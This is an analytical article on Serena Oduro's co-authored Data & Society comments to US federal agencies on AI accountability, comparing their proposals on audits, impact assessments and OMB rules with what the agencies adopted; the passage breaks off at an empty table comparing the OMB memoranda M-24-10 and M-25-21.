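# Serena Oduro's public comments to US federal agencies on AI accountability

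## Who Serena Oduro is and how federal comments work

Serena Oduro is a technology policy specialist at Data & Society, an independent nonprofit research institute that studies the social effects of data-driven technology, automation and artificial intelligence. In 2023 and 2024 she co-wrote three of the institute's submissions to US federal agencies, which had asked the public questions as they worked out how to govern AI. The submissions recommended how companies and government bodies should assess AI systems, who should check the results, and what people harmed by a system should be able to do about it.

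Submissions like these are routine in American government, and it is easy to overrate their legal weight.

### Requests for comment

A request for comment (some agencies call it a request for information) is a notice in which an agency asks the public questions before it writes a report, guidance or a rule. The agency publishes the notice in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, with a deadline and filing instructions. The first one Oduro answered, NTIA's *AI Accountability Policy Request for Comment*, appeared there on 13 April 2023.

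Anyone may respond to a federal request for comment. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP, 2025) invited ideas for a national AI plan from academics, industry groups, companies, state, local and tribal governments, and "any other interested parties". The formal requirements are light. Respondents to a 2024 request about how the government buys AI could skip questions and had only to keep to eight pages and leave out confidential material, according to JD Supra's *A Call for Public Input on AI Procurement*. Agencies also comment to one another. In November 2022, NTIA (2022) sent a comment to the Federal Trade Commission, which was considering rules on commercial surveillance.

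A comment's influence depends on the procedure. To issue a binding regulation, an agency normally has to follow the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which requires it to publish a proposed rule, take comments, and then publish the final rule with an explanation. Courts have read the act to mean that the agency must also respond to significant comments, roughly those that would call for a change in the rule if they were right. A judge can strike down a rule if the agency ignored such a comment, so commenters have some leverage even over an unfriendly agency.

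Oduro and her co-authors had no such leverage, because none of the three requests they answered was a rulemaking. The agencies were gathering material for a report, a national strategy and voluntary guidance. They could adopt a suggestion, quote it or ignore it, and a single request can draw a large number of comments. Benton Institute's *NTIA Receives More Than 1,400 Comments on AI Accountability Policy* (2023) reports roughly 1,447 for that request. The 2025 request for the national AI plan drew 10,068 responses. NITRD, the federal office that coordinates computing research, published them with a disclaimer that they do not represent the government's views.

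A comment in an inquiry can influence the agency only by persuasion. One advantage over a comment on a proposed rule is that it arrives before the agency has a draft to defend, when staff may welcome a usable definition or a ready-made list. The agencies also publish the comments, so congressional staff, journalists and other advocates can use the arguments.

The agencies themselves differ in what they can do with advice:

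- The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), in the Commerce Department, advises the president on telecommunications and information policy.
- The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also in the Commerce Department, develops measurement methods and technical standards, most of which companies are free to ignore.
- The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), in the Executive Office of the President, oversees the federal budget and tells agencies how to run themselves.
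- The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), also in the Executive Office, advises the president on science and technology.

OMB is the only agency on this list that routinely gives orders, and they go to other parts of the government. In late 2023, it asked for comments on a draft guidance memorandum about government AI without opening a rulemaking, yet agencies have to follow the final text.

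### Oduro's work and the filings she signed

Before moving to federal policy, Oduro worked in California as the 2020–2021 technology equity fellow at the Greenlining Institute, a racial and economic justice organization. According to Tech Policy Press' *Serena Oduro*, she supported the institute's sponsorship of AB 13, the Automated Decision Systems Accountability Act of 2021. In California, a bill's sponsor is the outside group that promotes it, not the legislator who introduces it. The bill, which did not become law, centered on impact assessments of automated decision systems, which are also central to her later filings.

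Oduro became a senior policy analyst at Data & Society. An earlier version of her staff profile, Data & Society's *Serena Oduro*, lists among her duties responding to agency requests for comment and leading the organization's involvement in the US AI Safety Institute. NIST set up the institute in November 2023, and Data & Society joined its consortium. As of June 2026, Oduro was the organization's policy manager. The newer profile, Data & Society's *Serena Oduro*, describes her as leading its state-level policy work, and Internet Policy Review's *Serena Oduro* also lists her as policy manager.

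Oduro's employer, Data & Society, is a research institute with a point of view. Its *Response to the White House OSTP Request for Information on National Priorities* (2023), which Oduro co-wrote, described its research as work that "challenges the power asymmetries created and amplified by technology in society". Seven months later, its *Response to Request for Information (RFI) Related to NIST's Assignments* (2024) said more mildly that the institute's work "illuminates the values and decisions that drive these systems". The milder wording may simply suit a standards agency better. Either way, the filings are best read as informed advocacy by people who research the subject and also want particular policies.

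Three known federal filings carry Oduro's name. The earliest is *Response to the NTIA's Request for Comment on AI Accountability Policy* (Oduro, Singh and Metcalf, 2023). The other two are the responses to OSTP and NIST just quoted.

| Date | Agency | Subject of the request | Co-authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June 2023 | NTIA | AI accountability policy | Ranjit Singh, Jacob Metcalf |
| 7 July 2023 | OSTP | National priorities for AI | Brian J. Chen, Sorelle Friedler |
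| 2 February 2024 | NIST | NIST's tasks under Executive Order 14110 | Jacob Metcalf, Ranjit Singh, Briana Vecchione, Meg Young |

Among Oduro's co-authors, Chen was the institute's policy director, Friedler was a senior policy fellow, Metcalf directed a research program, and Singh, Vecchione and Young were researchers. Nobody outside the group can tell who wrote which sentence, so the positions belong to all the signatories. Oduro did not sign everything the institute sent to the federal government in these years. Only Friedler and Chen signed Data & Society's *Response to the Request for Comments on OMB's Advancing Governance* (2023), its detailed reply to the OMB draft.

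Oduro has since written about how research reaches policymakers. In November 2025 she was first author of the article *Troubling translation*, with Alice Marwick, Charley Johnson and Erie Meyer. The abstract, in Internet Policy Review's *News and Research articles on Policy translation*, criticizes the common advice that researchers should "translate" their findings for officials. The four conclude from two case studies that relationships with policymakers matter more. That view is sobering coming from Oduro, whose job had included writing comments to agencies, because a comment submitted without such a relationship is almost entirely translation.

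### The documents behind the filings

Three federal documents come up repeatedly in the filings. None of them is a statute.

OSTP published the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights in October 2022. Despite the name, it creates no rights that a person could enforce in court. It applies to automated systems that could meaningfully affect people's rights, opportunities or access to critical resources and services, and it has five principles:

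- Safe and effective systems: developers should test a system before release, consult the communities it will affect, and keep monitoring it afterwards.
- Algorithmic discrimination protections: designers should check for unequal treatment by race, sex, disability and other protected traits, and correct it.
- Data privacy: people should have a say over data about them, and protection from unchecked surveillance.
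- Notice and explanation: people should know when an automated system is in use and why it contributed to an outcome that affects them.
- Human alternatives, consideration, and fallback: where appropriate, people should be able to opt out and reach a human who can put a problem right.

The Blueprint's technical companion adds practical steps under each principle. It is a large part of the Blueprint's appeal to the Data & Society authors, who could point OSTP to its own instructions and ask the government to carry them out.

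NIST published the AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 as a voluntary guide for organizations that design, develop, use or evaluate AI. It divides risk management into four functions. "Govern" covers policies and responsibilities inside the organization; "map" means establishing the context in which a system operates and what could go wrong there; "measure" means testing and tracking those risks; and "manage" means deciding which risks to act on and addressing them. The framework also lists the characteristics of a trustworthy system, including validity, safety, security, transparency, explainability, privacy and fairness. The sentence that matters most to Oduro and her colleagues is "AI systems are inherently sociotechnical in nature", which they quote back to NIST in the 2024 filing.

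On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which instructed the executive branch on the "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use" of AI. Biden told the Commerce Department to have NIST develop guidelines for AI safety and security and to have NTIA seek public comment on open-source models, according to a comment by TechFreedom (2024), a think tank wary of regulation. He also told OMB to issue guidance on how agencies use AI. In a passage with strong language on equity and civil rights, he named the Blueprint and the Risk Management Framework as steps to build on. Citing a president's own instructions is a good way to argue with an agency while that president is in office, and Data & Society did this in its comment to OMB. It quoted the passage at length and argued that part of the draft memorandum fell short of what Biden had ordered.

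President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Within the week he signed another, directing his advisers to write an AI Action Plan "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", as quoted by Tikhonovsky in *Trump Administration Seeks Public Comments for AI Action Plan*. The request for public comment that followed covered topics including data centers, chips, open-source development and procurement.

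The revocation of Executive Order 14110 affected the NIST filing most, because that filing answers questions about tasks Biden had assigned in the order. Oduro and her co-authors had sent the first two filings before the order existed. The Risk Management Framework remained in place because NIST had written it under a 2020 act of Congress.

### What "sociotechnical" means

Chen and Metcalf (2024), in *A Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy*, explain "sociotechnical" as viewing society and technology together "as one coherent system". Researchers at the Tavistock Institute in London developed the idea around 1950 while studying British coal mines, where new machinery had broken up small, self-directed crews and output had fallen short of expectations. The problem was how the miners had been reorganized around the machines, which themselves worked.

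In May 2024, Oduro and her colleague Tamara Kneese published a policy brief, *AI Governance Needs Sociotechnical Expertise*. Its clearest example is two crashes of self-driving cars, which the researchers Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe had analyzed using reports from federal accident investigators. By this account, both cars had appropriate technical safety measures, but they crashed because their human operators rarely used those measures or used them hesitantly. Tests of the car alone would have missed this problem, but studying how operators behave when they spend hours alone with a machine that nearly always drives correctly might have revealed it.

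The example is a bit too neat, because both the operator and the technology failed in the best-known crash of this kind. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board faulted the operator, who had been looking at her phone, and Uber's weak supervision of its operators. But it also found that the software never correctly classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk, and that Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving. This arguably supports the wider sociotechnical case, because the designers' mistake about human behavior became a fault in the code.

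Oduro and Kneese apply the idea to three kinds of work. The first is the assessment of generative AI, where one model serves so many purposes that evaluators cannot list its users and effects in advance. Much of this passage comes almost word for word from the NIST filing three months earlier, so the two are not independent support for the point. To show what qualitative methods can add, Oduro and Kneese cite University of Washington researchers who tracked their own use of generative AI over several months and found subtle bias against disabled people in some of the results.

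Audits, the second kind of work, have a better precedent. With support from the Department of Housing and Urban Development, researchers and community organizations ran large studies that exposed discrimination against Black home buyers and tenants. The classic method is to send out matched pairs of applicants who differ in race and compare how landlords or agents treat them. Auditors can do this without seeing how those decisions are made, and outsiders studying a company's proprietary algorithm are in the same position. The third kind of work is public participation, for which the social sciences already have tools such as focus groups, surveys and repeated testing with users.

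Oduro and Kneese end the brief by asking the government to hire people from the humanities and social sciences without also requiring technical skills, to make vendors show they have done sociotechnical evaluation before an agency buys from them, and to use these methods in all AI standards and guidelines. They add that they do not mean to devalue technical work.

Some of the brief's claims are stronger than its evidence. Oduro and Kneese write that early research shows positive outcomes "significantly increase" when developers integrate sociotechnical approaches. They cite a conceptual essay on handing tasks from people to machines, Safiya Noble's book on racism in search engines, and Karen Levy's study of surveillance in trucking. None of these works compares projects that used such approaches with projects that did not. To carry out the procurement request, a contracting officer would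 also need to tell an adequate sociotechnical evaluation from a token one, but the brief offers no minimum standard.

In September 2024, the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, and Data & Society cited the brief in a joint comment to the US AI Safety Institute as work they were building on. Oduro and Kneese had tied the brief's hiring recommendation to the National AI Talent Surge, a federal recruitment drive under Executive Order 14110, but Trump revoked the order eight months after they published.

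## The 2023 comment to NTIA on audits, impact assessments and certification

In April 2023, NTIA requested comments on how a company can prove to outsiders that its AI system works as it should. NTIA called this "assurance", meaning reliable evidence that a system is legal, effective, ethical and safe. It asked 34 questions, including what audits are for, when in a system's life they should happen, what they cost, and whether rules should differ by industry. Oduro, Singh and Metcalf answered eight of them in Data & Society's *Response to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration's Request for Comment* (2023).

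Several of the questions were about vocabulary. NTIA had noticed that officials and academics use "assessment" and "audit" differently. Often "assessment" meant a company's internal review and "audit" meant an external one, but NTIA added that insiders or outsiders could do either.

### Three definitions

Data & Society separates the terms by what the reviewer studies:

- An audit examines how a system functions on its own terms. The auditor checks it against a developer's claim, an independent standard, a contract, or ethical or scientific terms that a researcher has set.
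- An impact assessment examines what the system does to people, communities or the environment, measured against norms such as human rights or a community's expectations of fairness.
- A certification is an independent body's statement that a system has met criteria the body published beforehand.

Certification makes buying easier, because a purchaser can demand a certificate and vendors know in advance what they have to build. Audits mostly help engineers. A community needs an impact assessment to decide whether a system is just or desirable.

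In an invented example, a state buys a tool that decides who qualifies for help with home care. The vendor claims that the tool's decisions match those of experienced caseworkers 95% of the time, and the state uses it on 20,000 applications a year.

An auditor tests the tool on a year of old cases and finds that it disagrees with the caseworkers in 1,000 of them. That is exactly the 5% the vendor had admitted to, so the tool passes when measured against the vendor's claim. But suppose 600 of those errors fall on the 2,000 applicants whose earnings change from week to week, giving them an error rate of 30%, compared with about 2% for everyone else. The auditor will find this only if someone has asked for separate error rates. The tool will also score well if it copies caseworkers who were too strict.

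An impact assessor would start by interviewing applicants. The interviews might show that people give up on the online form before the tool processes their case, that denial letters contain no usable reason, and that disabled people go without care during the four months an appeal takes. The assessor could also ask whether the state should automate this decision at all. Without an auditor's help, the assessor might find many wrongful denials but not the faulty code that caused them.

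A certificate would show the state's purchasing office that the vendor had met published criteria, for instance on testing and record-keeping. It would not cover problems outside those criteria, and it might not cover changes the state makes later, such as raising the score an applicant needs.

Audits and assessments are harder to tell apart in practice. Data & Society calls audits "a largely technical exercise", but its definition lets a researcher set ethical terms, which could cover almost anything. The housing audits that Oduro and Kneese later recommended as a precedent measured how landlords and agents treated Black applicants, which looks more like an impact assessment under the 2023 definitions. The definition of certification is also inconsistent. The certifier vouches for the system in one sentence and for the process that produced it in the next, although a vendor can follow a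 good process and still sell a bad tool.

Still, the distinction helps in an argument with a vendor, who cannot use a clean audit to prove that the tool is good for applicants.

### The proposed regime

Oduro and her co-authors wanted more than clearer terms. They proposed that developers assess impacts under federal supervision. Data & Society describes the parts in different places, but together they make a sequence:

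1. An event in the system's development triggers the duty to assess it.
2. The developer documents the impacts it expects.
3. The developer submits that documentation, or a summary, to a government agency. Outside assurance organizations could act as go-betweens.
4. The agency requires significant consultation with people the system might affect.
5. The agency requires the developer to address harms that a change in design or deployment could reduce.
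6. The agency makes parts of the documentation public.
7. Members of the public can go to court over whether everyone followed the procedure.

In the home-care example, the agency could make the vendor fix how the tool handles irregular earnings. It is less clear whether the agency could make the state shorten its appeals, because the duties fall on developers. The co-authors also don't say what happens when no redesign would remove a harm. They want researchers to ask whether a technology is appropriate in the first place, but they give the agency no explicit power to refuse one.

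The trigger comes from the National Environmental Policy Act, which took effect in 1970. The act requires a federal agency to study the environmental effects of a major federal action, such as funding a highway or licensing a dam, before going ahead. Data & Society describes the trigger a little loosely, adding certain state funding and projects that cross state lines, neither of which triggers the act by itself.

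Most AI products need no federal license, so the co-authors suggest other triggers, including a developer's internal evaluation of a model and the model's integration into a system for a specific use. Both meet their main requirement for a trigger, which is that the design can still change. But a regulator may not be able to see either event. A dam builder has to apply for a license, while a software company decides for itself what counts as an internal evaluation and could postpone the paperwork by postponing the test.

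Data & Society wants assessment both before and after launch. An early assessment can prevent harm, and a later one can show that the earlier predictions were too high or too low. Privacy impact assessments can take place at any point before launch, and critics worry that the results come too late to change the design. The co-authors describe human rights impact assessments as reviews of harm a company has already done.

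The co-authors place audits on the same timeline. A company conducts first-party audits internally at any time during development, an auditor conducts a second-party audit before deployment, and an independent organization or researcher conducts a third-party audit after deployment. Elsewhere, these labels usually describe the auditor's relationship to the company, and an independent body can audit a system before release.

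Companies would probably resist the proposal's public access provisions most. Environmental law requires agencies to publish impact statements and take comments on them. Without a similar commitment, the co-authors argue, a company may withhold any assessment that makes it look bad. By contrast, the software trade group BSA predicted that companies would examine themselves less thoroughly if they had to publish the results. Its comment appears in NTIA's *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report* (Goodman, 2024). Both predictions are plausible. Data & Society wants policymakers to specify who sees the final report, the supporting evidence and the procedural records. This leaves room for a compromise, but Data & Society does not say who should see what.

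The filing also calls for a federal privacy law. It recommends limits on the reuse of personal data, regulation of data brokers, and closer scrutiny of sensitive areas. It also calls for "swift and accessible paths to due process and redress" but does not specify who would hear a complaint or what a successful complainant would get.

Finally, Data & Society asked NIST and the National Science Foundation to support research on three subjects: how to assess impacts with public participation, how much audits and assessments help reduce harm, and what else might make algorithms accountable. The second request was candid, because the organization wanted the government to require impact assessments before researchers had established how well they work.

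### The two research papers behind it

The co-authors note that they drew heavily on two papers by researchers at their institute and elsewhere. One, *Assembling Accountability* (2021), by Emanuel Moss, Singh, Metcalf and two colleagues, compares impact assessments in fields including finance, the environment, human rights and privacy. It divides impact assessment into ten components, including the "catalyzing event", the time frame, public access and public consultation. The NTIA comment follows several of these closely, including in their wording.

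*Taking Algorithms to Courts* (2023), by Metcalf, Singh and three colleagues, explains why the proposal involves judges. In the usual account, accountability has two parties, an actor (such as a developer) and a forum (such as a regulator) that can demand explanations and impose penalties. Metcalf and his colleagues argue that the public must be able to use the courts to make the regulator do its job, as environmental groups do when they sue over impact statements.

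People harmed by algorithms rarely get far in court because they lack documents, struggle to show standing (a personal injury that entitles someone to sue), and run into disputes over expert evidence. A public impact assessment would give them evidence to use there. For the same reason, the filing warns that a regulator dealing only with developers may come to depend on them to define and measure harm.

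Environmental law is a weaker precedent than the comment suggests. The National Environmental Policy Act requires agencies to study environmental harm but not to avoid it, and in 2025 the Supreme Court told judges to defer heavily to agencies on the scope and detail of those studies. Data & Society's regime would be stronger in one respect, because the agency could order changes. But an applicant who sues over procedure may win only a better impact assessment.

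### One agency or many?

The regime relies on "a federal agency", but Data & Society also predicts that US accountability measures will "inevitably be industry sector-specific". Health care, finance and education have different regulators, and Data & Society wants policymakers to start from each sector's existing rules before trying to define which technologies are risky.

These positions are consistent if "a federal agency" means whichever one already regulates the sector. That would also match the environmental model, in which each agency studies its own projects under a common statute. This reading works less well for a general-purpose AI model, which may have no sector when its developer first evaluates it, and that evaluation is one of the proposed triggers. The natural solution is for a central office to set the procedure and publish the records while sector regulators judge the harms.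 NTIA had asked about such a combination, but the co-authors did not describe one explicitly.

### Who pays the auditor?

An auditor who depends on a company for business has a reason to go easy on it. Data & Society warns that even formally independent auditors may come to depend on a good reputation with industry or with industry-friendly regulators. It suggests "alternate funding", pooled resources or other new mechanisms, but does not explain how they would work.

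One version would have every developer pay into a fund, from which a public body pays auditors at fixed rates. The body would also have to assign the auditors, because lenient auditors would still get more work if companies chose them. The best evidence for this arrangement comes from an experiment with industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013) by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and checked a sample of their pollution readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants cut their pollution.

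The experiment tested the measures as a package, so it cannot show how much the pooled money achieved by itself. AI auditing would also be harder to police, because two honest auditors may disagree about whether a benefits tool is fair, whereas an inspector can check an emissions reading by measuring the chimney again. Pooled funding would do little to limit the influence of industry-friendly regulators, who might be the ones assigning the audits.

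### The case for existing law

The Center for Growth and Opportunity, a research center at Utah State University, and the Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank, also sent comments to NTIA. Both stressed existing law and the costs of new mandates. According to Goodman, the Center for Data Innovation added that regulators should focus on the operators who deploy algorithms, because operators make the decisions that matter most to society. This is a good objection to a regime built around developers. In the home-care example, the state is the operator, and it sets the passing score, writes the denial letters and runs the appeals.

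The two sides disagree less about existing law than they appear to. Data & Society wants existing regulations to be the foundation for new policy, and four federal enforcement agencies declared in April 2023 that their laws already applied to automated systems. The dispute is over whether people can use those laws. An applicant who does not know that software rejected her, or cannot see how it did so, will have trouble proving discrimination, and trade secret protections make this harder.

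Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan's automated unemployment system wrongly accused about 20,000 people of fraud. Some of them sued in 2015, and the state did not settle until 2022. Existing law eventually helped, but an assessment before launch might have spared people years of trouble.

The comment is weaker on cost. It argues that companies willing to assess their systems lack a coherent set of rules and a market that rewards the effort, and it quotes the legal scholar Andrew Selbst on the value of catching risks before they become too expensive to correct. But it doesn't answer NTIA's question about what audits cost and who should pay. The US Chamber of Commerce put the figure at hundreds of thousands of dollars, while the Certification Working Group, another commenter, called the costs modest compared with those of development. That may be true for a large AI company but not for a small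 vendor selling software to three states.

Impact assessments can also cause long delays. Full environmental impact statements finished between 2010 and 2018 took four and a half years on average, according to the White House Council on Environmental Quality. If AI assessments took that long, products could be off the market before their assessments were finished.

### What NTIA recommended

NTIA published its report in March 2024, after an employee had read every comment. Most comments came from individuals writing for themselves, and about 175 came from organizations or their representatives. Goodman describes accountability as a chain in which information about a system allows independent evaluation, which leads to consequences through regulation, liability or the market. NTIA (2024) said these consequences should fall on those who impose unacceptable risks or make unfounded claims.

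The report has eight recommendations. Those closest to Data & Society's requests would have federal agencies:

- write guidelines for audits and auditors, and improve standard disclosures;
- fund research and hire staff with sociotechnical expertise;
- require independent evaluation of high-risk systems "as needed";
- build the capacity to deal with risks that cross sectors, possibly including public registries of high-risk systems, incidents and audits.

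Goodman cites the Data & Society filing in at least nine footnotes, including on privacy law, auditors' conflicts of interest and research into participatory assessment. She also quotes its complaint that voluntary documentation remains "scattered, and wholly unsynchronized", and adopts its definition of certification almost word for word. These citations don't prove that the filing influenced her. On privacy, the same footnotes name Google DeepMind and the US Chamber of Commerce, and more than 90% of the organizations that commented had raised the subject. The definition of certification is better evidence of influence, because Goodman credits it to Data & Society alone.

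Goodman favors having sector regulators do the work with support from a central capacity, which could be housed in existing or new agencies. This is roughly the solution the filing needed for dividing work between agencies.

Goodman stops short of the filing's main proposal. None of the eight recommendations would require developers to submit impact assessments to an agency, or require an agency to consult the public before a system goes into use. She treats impact assessments mainly as a form of self-assessment and leaves outside scrutiny to auditors. Her suggested audit covers data quality, risk to everyone affected, and whether the company sought the views of workers and communities. Much of what Data & Society had called assessment therefore becomes part of the audit. An auditor checks that the company consulted people, but those people get no new way to challenge the result.

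Alan Davidson, then head of NTIA, was more direct when he presented the report at Yale. In *Building an Ecosystem for AI Accountability*, Davidson (2024) argued that Washington should make independent audits compulsory for the riskiest AI systems, for example where people's health or physical safety is at stake. His model was financial auditing, which has shared standards and accredited auditors. Financial auditing also has the conflict of interest that worried Oduro and her co-authors, because companies pay their own auditors.

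The Center for Data Innovation thought even this went too far. Its analyst Hodan Omaar, quoted in ITIF's *NTIA Calls for Independent Audits of AI Systems in New Accountability Report* (2024), wanted businesses to hire AI engineers rather than "more auditors and lawyers" and preferred voluntary frameworks because they adapt faster. NTIA is an adviser to the president, so it could not impose audits on private companies.

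### What state laws now require

States have since made some of these practices mandatory for the largest AI developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires them to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour reporting deadline, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315, the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models. The audits begin in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

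The frontier laws use methods similar to those in the NTIA filing but target different harms. California's law, for example, addresses catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. It would not cover a small vendor's home-care tool, even if the tool wrongly turned away many people.

Other laws more closely address the harms Oduro and her co-authors had in mind. New York City requires bias audits of certain automated hiring tools. Goodman notes that in 2023 Connecticut required a public inventory of the state government's AI systems. The inventory must record whether anyone assessed each system's impact before the state began using it.

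## The 2023 White House comment and the rules for government use of AI

In May 2023, OSTP asked the public what a national AI strategy should contain. Chen, Friedler and Oduro signed Data & Society's answer on 7 July. They wanted the government to start from social goals, such as preventing cancer deaths or helping farmers cope with a warming climate, and to support AI only where it could plausibly help. Their most practical demands concerned federal agencies' own use of AI, because OMB was about to write rules for it.

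### Risks and certain harms

The co-authors thought that managing risk was necessary but not enough. Data & Society uses "risk" to mean the probability that a system will do harm, for instance by unjustly denying someone a benefit. Other harms are "less a probability, more a certainty", and careful testing will not remove them. As examples, the co-authors cite the energy that large language models consume and the industry's dependence on badly paid data workers, and they describe both as intrinsic to the technology.

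Energy use fits the description fairly well. A model consumes electricity even when all its answers are right, so a team that looks only for errors will miss this harm. But the harm depends on the size of the model and the source of the power, so the team can still reduce it.

Data work is a poor example of a certain harm, because the harm is certain only while companies keep wages low. A company could pay its data labelers more without changing the model, and the co-authors themselves ask for better pay for these workers a few pages later.

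A risk manager could also reply that a harm that is sure to happen is a risk with a probability of 100%. NIST's framework combines the probability of an event with the size of its consequences, so it can cover such cases. Still, the co-authors have a point about what risk management tends to leave out. If an agency's chatbot misinforms 2% of callers, engineers can try to reduce that to 1%, but their work won't show whether the chatbot was worth the electricity and labor it took.

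### What the co-authors wanted from OMB

The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights was voluntary, but OMB could give agencies orders. The co-authors therefore asked OMB to require every agency to apply the Blueprint's protections, with no exception for law enforcement. They also wanted the guidance to cover eligibility for federal grants. Federal money helps fund many state programs, including Medicaid home care, so a grant condition could apply to a state's home-care tool, which a rule limited to federal agencies' own software would not cover.

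Their other demand was that agencies add bias tests and impact assessments to their AI use case inventories and include every use they were required to list. Agencies have had to compile these public lists of AI uses each year under a December 2020 executive order, but the entries contained little more than a short summary.

Data & Society pointed to two omissions:

- The Justice Department had left out PATTERN, a tool that scores federal prisoners on how likely they are to reoffend and helps determine who can earn early release. The department's own research arm had found racial bias in it.
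- The Department of Homeland Security had left out the face matching in CBP One, a phone app for asylum seekers. The filing says it had proved ineffective for Black applicants, citing a news report of advocates' complaints.

Both cases show that the inventory was incomplete. They are weaker evidence for adding fields to it, because an agency that omits a tool will also omit the tool's bias tests. PATTERN does, however, support compulsory publication. The public could read about its bias because Congress had required the department to review the tool every year and publish the results.

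### Bans, human review and jobs

Oduro and her co-authors wanted to prohibit some uses of AI. One was affective computing by law enforcement, meaning software that claims to detect a person's emotions from their face or voice. They wrote that it would probably never work and that, even if it did, it would damage freedom of thought. They also wanted to ban making people accept constant surveillance as a condition of access to basic needs.

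Those two bans are clear enough to enforce, but the general principle behind them is not. Data & Society says that AI should never violate or limit "people's rights, opportunities, or access", but any eligibility system limits access, even when it correctly turns away someone who earns too much. Taken literally, the principle would prohibit much of the benefits software that Data & Society tries to make safer in the rest of the filing.

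The co-authors wanted to require human oversight of decisions that affect people's rights or opportunities. Their examples were a doctor's opinion on any medical decision, call center staff for benefits decisions, and a hiring manager's final say on any ranking of candidates. They expected this to protect the public and save jobs, but it could easily save jobs without protecting the public. An agency might keep a caseworker employed to approve 300 recommendations a day, and at that speed she would catch few mistakes.

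In the filing, Oduro and her co-authors also ask for data labeling and similar work to become "good, well-paying American jobs" with full labor rights. This would help the Americans who got the jobs, but the low-paid overseas workers whose conditions the co-authors had just criticized might lose their work.

### The December 2023 comment

OMB published its draft memorandum on 1 November 2023, and Data & Society commented on 5 December. Friedler and Chen signed the comment, but Oduro did not. The announcement, *Response to OMB's Artificial Intelligence Draft Memorandum* (Friedler and Chen, 2023), also lists only their names. The comment shows the institute's position and the views of two of Oduro's July co-authors, but it is not evidence of what she thought of the draft.

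OMB's draft listed uses of AI that agencies should presume to be rights-impacting, such as forecasting crime, deciding on government benefits and detecting emotions. Agencies would have to follow minimum practices for these uses, including an impact assessment, testing in real conditions, checks for discrimination, and consultation with affected groups. An agency that could not meet these requirements would not be allowed to use the system.

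Data & Society supported this design, supplied pages of references to harms the listed systems had already caused, and asked for changes:

- Agencies should apply the same practices to purchased systems as to their own, write them into contracts, and hire a separate evaluator to test what they buy.
- Agencies should never be able to waive six of the practices, including impact assessments, real-world testing and monitoring for discrimination. They should justify each of the other waivers separately and publish the reasons.
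- OMB should delete the words "to the extent practicable" from the consultation requirement, because understaffed agencies would use them as an excuse.
- Agencies should collect only the data they need and give people the main reasons for a decision against them.

In this comment, Friedler and Chen repeated their July requests that OMB extend the practices to grants and put test results and impact assessments in the inventory. The Justice Department had listed only four AI uses, and PATTERN was not among them. Friedler and Chen suggested that agencies might be leaving out software they had bought or tools that seemed too simple to count as AI. PATTERN uses regression, an old statistical method, but a regression model trained on data is a form of machine learning.

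Friedler and Chen later took a milder position on emotion detection than the July one. They supported including it on OMB's list, which would have let an agency use it after meeting the minimum practices.

### The worry about slower public services

Other commenters feared that uniform procedures would delay useful technology. Stanford RegLab (2023) sent OMB a letter from Daniel Ho, Jennifer Pahlka and other specialists in government technology, who wrote in their individual capacity. They supported much of the draft but objected to applying the same practices to AI in every government benefit or service. A broad reading of that category would include campsite permits and the price of mailing a package. The Postal Service, which began using software to read characters in 1965, could not practically let every sender opt out.

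Delay also hurts people. Before the pandemic, states paid 97% of unemployment claims on time, but that share fell below 60% when applications surged. The Internal Revenue Service had a backlog of 10.2 million paper returns while it had people typing in numbers that software could have read.

The signers wanted the practices to apply only when AI is "the principal basis" for a decision. They also wanted agencies to judge a tool against the process it replaces. Suppose human examiners wrongly reject 20% of applicants in one group and 10% in another, and a new tool reduces those rates to 8% and 4%. The draft might have barred the tool because it still treats the groups unequally, even though both groups would be better off with it.

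Five days after the RegLab letter, Data & Society argued that a preset list can save agencies time, because OMB has in effect already done the risk assessment for uses with a record of harm. This partly answers the letter. It works for a tool like PATTERN, since agencies don't need a new study to establish that a prisoner's risk score affects his rights. It doesn't help much with software that reads digits on a benefits form, because there the burden comes from the required practices themselves, and the list could impose them on a harmless tool. An agency's chief AI officer could exempt such a tool, but the RegLab signers expected officials to avoid doing so because an exemption invites scrutiny.

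The two groups also disagreed about explaining individual AI decisions. According to the RegLab letter, the scientific basis for doing so was lacking. Friedler and Chen, responding to a similar caveat in the draft, wrote that existing software can estimate how much each input mattered, and that lenders already have to give specific reasons when they refuse credit. The lending example is convincing for a scoring tool with a few dozen inputs, but much less so for a language model that summarizes a medical file.

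### What OMB adopted and what survived

OMB issued the final memorandum, M-24-10, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management*, on 28 March 2024. It gave agencies until 1 December to adopt the minimum practices or stop using any AI that did not comply, unless they obtained an extension or waiver. OMB explained its choices in *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024), a separate reply to the 208 comments it had received.

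M-24-10 stayed in force after Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, because the revocation left in place the actions agencies had already taken under the order (Brookings, *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*). In a March 2025 letter published by the ACLU (2025), researchers and civil rights groups urged OMB to keep the inventories and minimum practices. On 3 April, OMB replaced M-24-10 with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), which merged rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI into one category, "high-impact AI".

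| Subject | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
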